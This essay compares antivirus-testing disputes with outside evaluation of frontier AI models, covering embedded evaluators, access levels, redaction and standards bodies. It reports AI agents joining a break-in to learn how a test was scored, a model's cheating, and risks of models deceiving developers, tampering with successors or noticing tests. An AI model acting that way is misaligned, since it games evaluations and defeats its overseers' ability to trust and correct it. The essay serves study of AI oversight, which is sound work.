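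The judge also thought that granting an injunction would hurt NSS more than refusing one would hurt CrowdStrike. Security products change so quickly that the public would have little interest in a result published after a long delay. A testing firm would be in danger if any vendor could block a report by questioning its methods, while CrowdStrike could rebut a wrong result in public. The judge cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, a federal law that voids standard contract terms that restrict customers from assessing a product's performance. The judge used the Act only as evidence of the public's interest in such tests and did not decide whether it voided CrowdStrike's own ban on competitive analysis.

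The judge made this ruling against CrowdStrike within three days, but the lawsuit lasted more than two years. Vikram Phatak, the chief executive of NSS, told CyberScoop that the pending case limited what his firm could say and kept it "from debating the facts publicly". The judge had counted on such debate to expose any mistakes. A lab also has to pay its lawyers for as long as a case lasts, so a small lab may withdraw a sound result if defending it would cost more than the test brought in.

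NSS rated CrowdStrike's Falcon "Caution", a rating that only one other vendor in the report received, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails in Bid to Stop NSS Labs from Publishing Test*. In May 2019 the two companies settled on confidential terms, which also ended CrowdStrike's part in an antitrust suit that NSS had brought. NSS retracted the result and said that its test had been incomplete and that it had not properly configured Falcon with its prevention features on. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* quotes NSS's "sincere apology" for publishing inaccurate results.

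Because the settlement is confidential, outsiders cannot tell how freely NSS made this admission. But NSS named a specific and serious fault, since a protection test means little if the tester has left the protection off. The judge had called the data "likely true and legitimately obtained". CrowdStrike's bad rating stood for more than two years, and the judge's point about old results applies to corrections too, because by 2019 few buyers were probably still using a table published in 2017.

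No court decided whether the test was accurate. CrowdStrike's claims were about how NSS had obtained the software and what it had promised to keep secret. A disparagement claim would have depended on whether the report was false, though it could also have taken years. Letting the vendor check the settings before publication would be quicker, but that requires cooperation, and CrowdStrike had told NSS to stop the test.

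### Cylance and its resellers

Cylance, an American vendor whose product used machine learning to recognise malware, seldom took part in public tests. AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas' *Product Comparative Real-World Protection Test* (2016) describes how the two labs tried to buy a licence through two IT firms, one in Italy and one in Austria, but neither firm could get one. A third party then let the labs use its own licence.

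The labs paid for the test themselves. Cylance's product blocked 92% of 110 malware samples, while a Kaspersky product blocked 98%. Cylance's also stopped 29 of 40 attacks that exploited flaws in other software, and Kaspersky's stopped 39. With only 110 samples, the difference in the malware test could be partly luck, but the difference in the exploit test is too large for that.

A vendor can refuse to sell to a lab without proving that the lab has done anything wrong. AV-Comparatives and MRG Effitas (2016) wrote that a few newer vendors did not sell their products to testing labs and might revoke a licence key.

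Cylance also got a test withdrawn without suing anyone. It had been touring with a demonstration in which its product beat competing products, including one from Sophos. According to Sophos' *Thoughts on Comparative Testing* (2016), a customer at one event found that Cylance had switched off some of the Sophos product's default protections, and the Sophos product won once they were switched back on. Sophos then ran its own comparison, using a copy of Cylance's product from a reseller, and posted a video of it on YouTube.

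Sophos says that Cylance contacted the reseller about licence compliance and threatened "retribution" unless the reseller got Sophos to withdraw the video. The reseller feared a lawsuit and asked Sophos to take the video down, which it did. This is a competitor's account, and one reader commented that Cylance was only enforcing a confidentiality agreement. Sophos's own licence also had restrictions, since Sophos complained that Cylance's demonstrations violated it.

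Resellers are easy to pressure because they earn money from the vendor's products and nothing from the test. The judge in Delaware read NSS's report before deciding that NSS could publish it. No independent party reviewed Sophos's video before it disappeared, so the public never learned whether the test was fair or the reseller had broken its contract.

BlackBerry's *The Hidden Cost of Pay-to-Play AV Testing* (2016) gives the side of Cylance, which BlackBerry later bought. It accuses older vendors of colluding with labs that gave them perfect scores, and points out that Symantec had commissioned one of the labs' tests. It is fair to ask about payment, but payment doesn't explain Cylance's results in the test the labs had paid for themselves.

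Cylance also claimed that the labs' samples favoured vendors already familiar with those samples. An anonymous tester quoted in SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* said this could be true of samples from vendors, shared collections or large companies. But he believed most labs also looked for new threats themselves. He thought Cylance's difficulties with the other samples showed the limits of its approach.

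Cylance preferred customers to run their own tests and gave them samples to use. In April 2017 SecurityWeek described one such test with 48 files, in which Cylance's product detected all of them and competing products missed some. At least seven of the files contained no malware, so Cylance's perfect score included at least seven false positives. Cylance explained that it altered known malware to make it unfamiliar, and that the changes sometimes broke the malware. Phatak of NSS, which CrowdStrike was suing at the time, defended Cylance's approach and criticised only its execution. But a customer who tests with the seller's samples gives up most of what an outside lab provides.

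### Testing an AI model under its terms of service

Confidentiality contracts usually govern the testing of unreleased AI models. After release, anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms of service, which work much like a software licence. The security cases suggest how a dispute over those terms might go.

An evaluator with its own account can't argue, as NSS could with CrowdStrike, that it never had to click through the developer's terms. The evaluator could ask a company that already uses the model to run the tests, but that company would then be in the same position as Constellation or Sophos's reseller, and it might depend on the model for its whole business.

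The terms may also forbid testing without mentioning it. For example, a ban on attempts to get round the model's protections is a sensible rule against criminals, but read literally it also applies to an evaluator checking whether the protections work. The evaluator may send thousands of disguised requests for dangerous help, which look just like misuse to the developer's monitoring systems.

A developer that objects to a test seldom needs to go to court, because it can suspend the evaluator's account, much as an antivirus vendor can revoke a licence key. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the suspension stops the work immediately. The evaluator can still publish what it has already found, but it can't repeat a disputed test or examine the next version. If anyone can download the model, as with Llama 4, the evaluator keeps its copy, so the developer would have to sue to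 stop the testing.

If a developer did sue, the Delaware ruling would help most evaluators. Someone who asks a model questions and counts the harmful answers learns how well its protections work without learning how the developer built them. But some research goes further. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind has studied attacks that extract personal information from a model's training data and attacks that steal parts of the model itself. A court might well see the second kind as taking a trade secret, even if the researcher only wanted to show that the attack was possible.

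The Consumer Review Fairness Act might also help if a company's standard terms forbid an evaluator to publish. But as the Delaware court described the Act, it voids that term and does not require the company to keep anyone as a customer.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and loss of access. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer one that combines a legal promise not to sue such testers with a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for the research. Testers would need both, because in the security cases a legal promise would have prevented CrowdStrike's lawsuit but would not have helped the labs that could not buy Cylance's product.

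Many speakers supported such protections at an October 2024 workshop organised by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker noted in its report on the event that software security already had legal protections, reporting channels and rewards for people who find flaws, but that AI did not yet have the same infrastructure.

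It is hard to decide who counts as a good-faith tester. Someone who wants to make a weapon can claim to be doing research, and the developer cannot easily check. The developer could ask testers to register beforehand, but then it would be choosing its own critics. A university or another outside body could vet them instead, though this would take time and might exclude testers without institutional backing.

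Good faith also includes giving the developer a chance to fix a flaw before others can exploit it. Carlini told the workshop that penetration testers have established rules about whom to tell and when, whereas he had just posted his papers about AI flaws online. It isn't always clear whom to tell, since a flaw in one model can affect every company that has built a product on it. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a reporting system for AI flaws that includes a process for settling disputes. Unlike a promise not to sue, such a process would also protect developers from mistaken reports.

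### Immunity for licensed evaluators

*The Great American AI Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft from June 2026, would give some evaluators legal protection. Large developers would have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to check how they manage catastrophic risks. They would also have to give it timely access to the materials, staff and systems it reasonably needed, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. A developer therefore could not shut out an IVO as Cylance had shut out the labs.

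The draft would also make IVOs immune from lawsuits, but only those over losses connected with a catastrophic risk that materialises. Kalkar and colleagues summarise this as immunity except for wilful misconduct, which makes it sound broader than it is. If an IVO approved a developer's precautions and someone then used the model in a deadly attack, the victims or their families could sue the IVO only with clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct had caused the death or serious injury.

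Suppose that the IVO reports serious faults, no catastrophe follows, and the developer sues, claiming that the report broke a confidentiality agreement or revealed a trade secret. The immunity does not appear to cover this claim, because the developer's loss comes from the report. All three of CrowdStrike's claims against NSS would be of this kind. The draft would thus protect an IVO better if it missed a danger than if it reported one and the developer sued over the report.

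Limiting liability for catastrophes is reasonable because few small organisations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. The draft also penalises leniency in another way, since an IVO would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophic risks. But it offers no matching protection if a developer sues over a critical report, and evaluators without a licence would get no immunity at all.

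A broader immunity would create a new problem if it left developers unable to correct a false result. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a way to handle corrections outside the courts. The developer could respond to the findings, and a panel of other IVOs not involved in the evaluation would examine any technical dispute. Unresolved objections would stay visible in the record. In the dispute between NSS and CrowdStrike, such a panel could have checked fairly quickly whether NSS had switched on Falcon's prevention features.

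## Access to unreleased models and the right to publish

NSS Labs got CrowdStrike's product through a reseller, and the labs that tested Cylance's product used a third party's licence. Neither route exists for an unreleased AI model, so an evaluator has to ask the developer for access, and the developer can attach conditions. The two sides therefore use a contract to settle, before testing, most of the issues that CrowdStrike and NSS fought over in court after testing.

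CrowdStrike had to convince a judge that publication would do it irreparable harm, and it failed, but a developer whose contract requires its consent for publication can block it by withholding consent. An evaluator that published anyway would have a weaker defence than NSS had, because an evaluator working inside a developer has little except confidential information to report. Even if the evaluator won in court, it would still need the developer's permission to access the next model.

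Such conditions were common before embedded evaluation became a public issue. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it. They let METR publish three very different time horizons and an account of the model's cheating, so at least some unflattering results got through. But readers could not see what changes, if any, OpenAI had asked for. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, OpenAI said that it reported outsiders' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to choose which findings to include.

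### The pledges of autumn 2026

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model may do serious harm while only the developer is using it, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testing the model alone can't reveal those. Finally, the model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is supported by the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during development, before any test of a finished model could have caught the problem.

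In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published that month also called for time to fix problems before publication.

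However, Reuters reported in October, citing two unnamed people, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in negotiations on 5 October. By 8 October, one of those people said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

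Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new firms, however, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

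These replies confirm part of the account. Anthropic has a reason to treat new firms differently, since those firms may not know which details are sensitive. But the public doesn't know a new firm's work either, and would have to judge the firm by reports Anthropic had approved.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in which evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. The White House accord that leading developers signed in late September included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

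On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

### Who decides at each step

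Transluce described its agreement in unusual detail. The table follows the evaluation from beginning to end. The first row is based on Reuters, the row on interviews on Mother Jones, and the rest on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Step | Who decides | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | OpenAI | The evaluator can decline |
| Scope | Both, by negotiation | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
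| Staff | OpenAI approves Transluce's people | It can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Models and documents | OpenAI | Transluce can ask for more and will report what OpenAI refused |
| Interviews | OpenAI | Transluce can speak to researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Time | Both, by negotiation | Six weeks from early December |
| Redaction | OpenAI can request it | It covers intellectual property and other non-public information |
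| Conclusions and text | Transluce | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it is part of the organisation that controls Transluce's access. Like an antivirus lab, Transluce decides its own conclusions, but OpenAI has the final say over much of the evidence behind them.

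### Choosing the question

OpenAI gave the four organisations different jobs. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the descriptions at length. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
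- If a model reasoned its way towards subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

This follows Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. A specific claim is useful because evidence can count against it. For example, a single attempt at subversion in the records of internal use would show that the third claim is false. Finding none would support the claim only to the extent that the search was thorough, and OpenAI decides which records Apollo can search. A list of claims also leaves gaps, and thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

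METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within the run. But it proposed a broad survey of such behaviour in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". METR also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example. A second METR project, on OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on an agreement about its scope.

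Goodfire's role is more like consulting. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will publish some. This work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat the results as an independent test.

### How deeply an evaluator can look

Access can range from a chat window to a copy of the training code. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide what a developer can grant into access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They combine the first two into three levels, which they believe match the standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

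| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some of the model's internal values as well | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box: see all the internal values and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

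Deeper access can reveal what ordinary questioning would miss. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each possible next piece of text. The evaluator can then write out the dangerous answer and calculate how likely the model is to give it, without waiting for it to appear. This works only for answers the evaluator has thought of, and only for their exact wording.

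Evaluators can look for tests the developer forgot if they know which ones it has already run, and can attack the weakest part of its safeguards if they know how those work. They also need time to design tests for the particular model and correct their own mistakes. Charnock and colleagues found that the time allowed ranged from no time before release to more than 20 business days. Apollo and the AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

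By these measures, the November agreements are a real improvement. Transluce's six weeks are about 30 business days, less any holidays. It will see the model's raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. The access to the model itself that Transluce describes is closer to black-box, though it can also use some of its own tools. Goodfire's work requires access to the model's internals. Stating the three kinds of access separately therefore describes these agreements better than assigning them a single level.

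The levels also leave out most of what an employee knows. They were meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, which mainly measure what a model can do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and discussions with staff. METR's October proposal, as Mother Jones quotes it, asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee "studying similar questions". The difference between "some" and "comparable" matters because an employee who discovers an unexpected problem can usually follow it into another system without negotiating a new scope.

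Critics were right that the November terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI planned a broader assessment for early 2027 but had not finalised the details. Nathan Calvin, another critic whom thezvi quotes, considered the projects reasonable as a first step.

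### Talking to employees

METR (2025) has already used interviews with key employees, along with internal documents and written answers, to review an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Employees can tell an evaluator which documents to request or which problems the official account leaves out, but the developer can still choose whom the evaluator meets.

According to Von Arx, only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at OpenAI at all. One of them, Apollo, has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts its team and whom OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

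Apollo also agreed not to publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for three weeks. If Apollo finds the gap in the system's records, it no longer needs to rely on the engineer's word, though OpenAI may still ask it to redact the evidence. If Apollo doesn't have those records, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. This requirement protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also reveals to OpenAI what Apollo has heard, and sometimes perhaps from whom. An engineer who expects this may say less.

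Employees had a recent reason to be careful, because in the weeks before the November announcement OpenAI had dismissed three of them for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. According to CNBC, two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed his account and said it remained committed to outside assessment.

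Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the employees shared and what the policy allowed. Both accounts may be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important. thezvi says all three had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees now have to consider them when deciding whether to answer an evaluator's question. A clear written rule protecting good-faith answers to an approved evaluator would help, as long as the evaluator can also hear from employees the company did not select.

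### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn on site. After the July break-in, OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research to examine what its models had done. OpenAI and the investigators planned two days at the company, but the work took six days over three visits, according to Reuters. The investigators noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

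Their August report concluded that about 700 of some 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on tasks) had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Nobody could have learned this by questioning the finished model from outside, because the evidence was in OpenAI's records.

But the three investigators had far more material than they could read, and wrote that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and that researchers lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents do when they work together. The report is therefore stronger evidence for events that the investigators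 could trace in particular transcripts than for claims about the motives of hundreds of agents.

More days would have helped with reading the transcripts, but not with checking whether they were complete. An evaluator can notice missing data only if something else points to it, such as a reply to a message that isn't there. An antivirus lab doesn't have this problem because it runs the attack and keeps the records itself. Giving incident investigators access to the original logs at the start would be an improvement, because the company would not have to prepare a selection for them.

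OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been lost. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

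This admission matters more than the redactions, because readers can't see where wording has been softened as they can with redacted text. Like MITRE, whose programme lost vendors after a harder test, the investigators risked losing future access if they were stricter. By acknowledging this, they at least alerted readers to consider the pressure when judging the report's tone.

### The case for secrecy

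Developers have good reasons to keep some material private. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture, and that a version of the model without refusals would be useful to a criminal. They add that an evaluator working for several developers might accidentally pass one company's methods to another.

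According to the paper, developers can manage most of these risks with measures other industries already use. Evaluators could work through a controlled connection that lets them run deeper tests without obtaining a copy of the model. The developer could give them temporary accounts, log what they open, and keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room. These precautions take up the developer's staff time, so the paper recommends standard procedures and a single coordinator for each evaluation.

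Some precautions would also give the developer more control over the evaluator. Under one common security rule, people get only the information they need for their role, and in an evaluation the developer will usually decide what they need. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work. An observer might prevent theft but would also learn which problems the evaluators were pursuing before they had reached a conclusion.

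The companies also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but METR is small and works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It could manage a ban on individuals if it could field two teams, but a ban on the whole organisation would take away one of the few evaluators able to notice that one company had solved a problem the other still had.

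### What readers get to see

The hardest cases are those in which a trade secret is also the evidence of danger. In November 2026 METR published a report on how much Anthropic's AI systems were speeding up the company's own research. AI that helps build better AI could make progress much faster. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and that METR acknowledged the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

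Anthropic did not use its redactions to suppress an uncomfortable conclusion. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But readers who doubt METR's view of the bottlenecks can't check it and have to rely on METR's competence and independence, whereas a vendor that doubts an antivirus result can ask for the sample.

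Readers need to know at least where the gaps are. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) used a version of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version left out, and METR tried to mark where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI similarly lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

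The rule against redacting findings because they are unfavourable is valuable but hard to enforce, since an unfavourable finding about an unreleased model will nearly always contain confidential information too. Someone who can read both the full and redacted versions needs to check the reason for each deletion. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can compare them with the public report. A government body such as the AI Security Institute would be a more convincing judge because it does not belong to OpenAI.

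Barring Transluce from publishing results about internal models is a more serious limit than ordinary redaction. Apollo's main argument for embedded evaluation was that some of the worst risks arise before release, and Transluce will have access to at least one unreleased model. If that model deceives its developers and the released ones do not, Transluce can tell the committee but cannot publish the result. OpenAI could protect its technical secrets with a narrower rule that let Transluce publish the type and severity of a problem without identifying the model.

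A delay before publication is easier to defend. If an evaluator finds a way round a model's safeguards, publishing it immediately could help criminals. OpenAI's protocols include a period for responsible disclosure. The contract should set an end date for this period, because otherwise the developer could keep a finding private by taking a long time to fix the flaw.

Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027, and Apollo's project is longer. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

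## Who writes the rules for testers

OpenAI negotiated separately with each of its embedded evaluators over access, staff and publication. Security vendors and testers similarly used to argue over each test separately. In 2008 they founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) to agree on common rules. WeLiveSecurity's *AMTSO press release approved testing guidelines* (2008), a post on ESET's blog, describes an industry that had until then been "purely and negatively reactive" towards tests it disliked. Ten years later a tester sued AMTSO, claiming that vendors were using the common rules against it.

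### AMTSO's principles and protocol

AMTSO's first list had nine principles, according to eWeek, and the current one has ten. AMTSO's *The Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2018) begins with the rule that testing must not endanger the public. Most of the other principles concern accuracy. Testers should treat all products equally, check that samples are correctly classified as malicious or harmless, use enough samples, and draw only conclusions that the results support. Everyone must act in good faith, which rules out cheating and threats. AMTSO also encourages testers to disclose when a vendor has paid for a test or supplies a large part of their income, ideally in a footnote to the report.

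AMTSO later admitted that these principles were too general to improve testing much. Its members moved ahead with draft standards in May 2017, after "several recent controversies" over published tests (Jacob, 2017, *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*). Three months earlier, CrowdStrike had tried to stop NSS Labs from publishing test results. AMTSO sided with testers on the general question at the time, stating that they have a right to check vendors' claims (quoted in Sophos, 2017, *Independent testing isn't perfect but it still helps make security products better*).

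The first full version of the protocol followed in June 2018. A revised version, AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), requires testers to notify every vendor whose product they may include, at least five business days and no more than two months before the test. AMTSO counts only Monday to Thursday as business days, so the minimum is about a week. The tester's plan explains the test's purpose, method, product settings, scoring and sample selection. A vendor can ask the tester to leave its product out, but the tester doesn't have to agree.

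A vendor can also register as a "participant" at no extra charge. It may then check how the tester has configured its product and comment publicly on the results. In return, it must disclose any important difference between the tested product and the one its customers get, and any feature that treats files differently if they have names that testers are known to use. These rules would have covered both Qihoo's choice of engine and Tencent's list of file names.

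The penalties are mild. Participants must not interfere with a lab that obtains their products legally, but a vendor that breaks this rule mainly risks losing its status as a participant, and with it the right to comment on the test. That loss matters little to a vendor that wants to stop the test. AMTSO can also refuse to confirm that a test followed the protocol, but its confirmation does not vouch for the accuracy of the results. A tester may follow the protocol and still show its evidence only to vendors that pay for consulting, as long as the test plan says so.

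Security vendors held most of the seats in the group that wrote these rules. Of the 15 members listed in the 2019 version, ten worked for vendors, including CrowdStrike and Symantec, and two worked for testing labs. The other three came from AMTSO itself and AppEsteem, a company that certifies software. A representative of NSS Labs had contributed to an earlier version.

### NSS Labs' antitrust complaint

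In September 2018 NSS Labs sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET in a federal court in California. CrowdStrike's own lawsuit against NSS was still running. NSS's argument, as TechTarget's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* and AMTSO's law firm, Schwabe, describe it, went roughly as follows:

1. Vendors outnumber testers, both in the market and in AMTSO, so they can outvote them.
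2. AMTSO's members adopted a standard that makes testers reveal in advance how they will test. NSS compared this to giving vendors the answers before an exam.
3. The standard is voluntary in name, but vendors used it to shun NSS. They also wrote licences that kept NSS from buying their products legally for public tests.
4. The vendors were therefore conspiring to boycott a tester, which broke antitrust law.

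The first premise was plainly true. The second was exaggerated, since a test plan describes the method but does not include the samples. The plan can still help a vendor prepare a special version of its product, which is presumably why the protocol requires participants to disclose such versions. The case depended mostly on the third premise, because a standard that testers can safely ignore does them little harm.

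The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. AMTSO argued that its standard was voluntary and helped competition by making tests more reliable. It also relied on a 2004 law that gives standards organisations some protection in antitrust cases.

In August 2019 the court dismissed all of NSS's claims. American antitrust law treats a few kinds of agreement, including some boycotts, as illegal "per se", so the accuser doesn't have to prove that they harmed competition. The court refused to apply this rule to AMTSO because its standard appeared to promote competition, and it quoted at length from the foreword where AMTSO explained its aims. It also found that AMTSO could not take part in a boycott because it did not compete in the market. NSS had alleged only that AMTSO's members voted for a voluntary standard. A vendor majority among the members did not amount to coercion, and NSS was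 free not to follow the standard. According to TechTarget, the judge also ruled that NSS had failed to show how the alleged conspiracy damaged the market.

On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would break the law. The court therefore never decided whether the vendors had shunned NSS, and Symantec's motion had not challenged the conspiracy allegations. The ruling also offers little guidance on a standard that AMTSO leaves voluntary but that powerful vendors make compulsory by refusing to deal with anyone who ignores it. In that case the coercion would come from the vendors rather than AMTSO, and NSS would have needed to describe in more detail what each vendor had done.

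The court also left open how much the 2004 law protects standards organisations. The Department of Justice had intervened unexpectedly to argue that a court must examine the facts before it applies the law. AMTSO's lawyers at Schwabe objected that a standards organisation would then have to go through a trial to show that the law protected it from one. The objection serves their client, but it is a reasonable worry for a small nonprofit.

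The judge had allowed NSS to file a revised complaint, but NSS Labs (2019) withdrew the suit on 3 December while keeping the right to sue again. It said AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced in its structure". AMTSO called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit" and did not say whether it had changed anything.

By then NSS, which had once tested products against their vendors' wishes, had also become gentler with vendors. In its 2019 test of protection software for company computers, it hid the names of low-scoring products, so it no longer told buyers which ones to avoid. Its chief executive called this approach "promote, not demote" and did not blame the lawsuits for it.

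Each AI developer decides alone who sees its unreleased models, so it could shut out a critical evaluator more easily than antivirus vendors could, without a common standard or a secret agreement. An evaluator bringing a case like NSS's would usually have to show that several developers had acted together, since antitrust law seldom forces one company to deal with another.

### Who makes the rules in AI

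Only developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes what members do "rather than prescribed standards", and developers choose when to bring in outside evaluators and how deeply to involve them. The forum acknowledges that evaluators design their studies differently because technical standards are lacking, which makes results hard to compare.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of a third-party evaluation. Conrad Stosz of Transluce and colleagues have proposed that nobody evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family own shares, a rule that Kalkar and colleagues endorse. Evaluators can adopt a rule about shares by themselves, but rules about access have no effect unless developers accept them.

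Governments cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. In July 2026, the network issued its first guidance for third-party evaluators, *Best Practice*, which covers only tests that a computer can grade. It advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, to compare automatic grades with human ones on a sample, and to record every change they make to prompts or scoring while they refine a test.

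Industry had some influence on this guidance too. Network members discussed best practices with company representatives at a meeting in December 2025, according to NIST (2026), the American standards agency. NIST also says the US member will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, so governments have their own stake in the rules.

American states have gone further by passing laws. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires large developers to have outside auditors examine how they assess catastrophic risks. In September California enacted SB 813, which lets a state agency designate independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors.

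| Rules | Who decides on them | What they require | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMTSO's protocol | Vendors and testers | Notice, a test plan and a right to comment | AMTSO can refuse to confirm a test |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators | Minimum conditions for an evaluation | Nobody, though evaluators can refuse work |
| Frontier Model Forum's report | Developers | Nothing | Nobody |
| The network's guidance | Ten government members | Nothing binding | Nobody |
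| California SB 813 | State legislature | Designation of IVOs by 2028 | Government Operations Agency |
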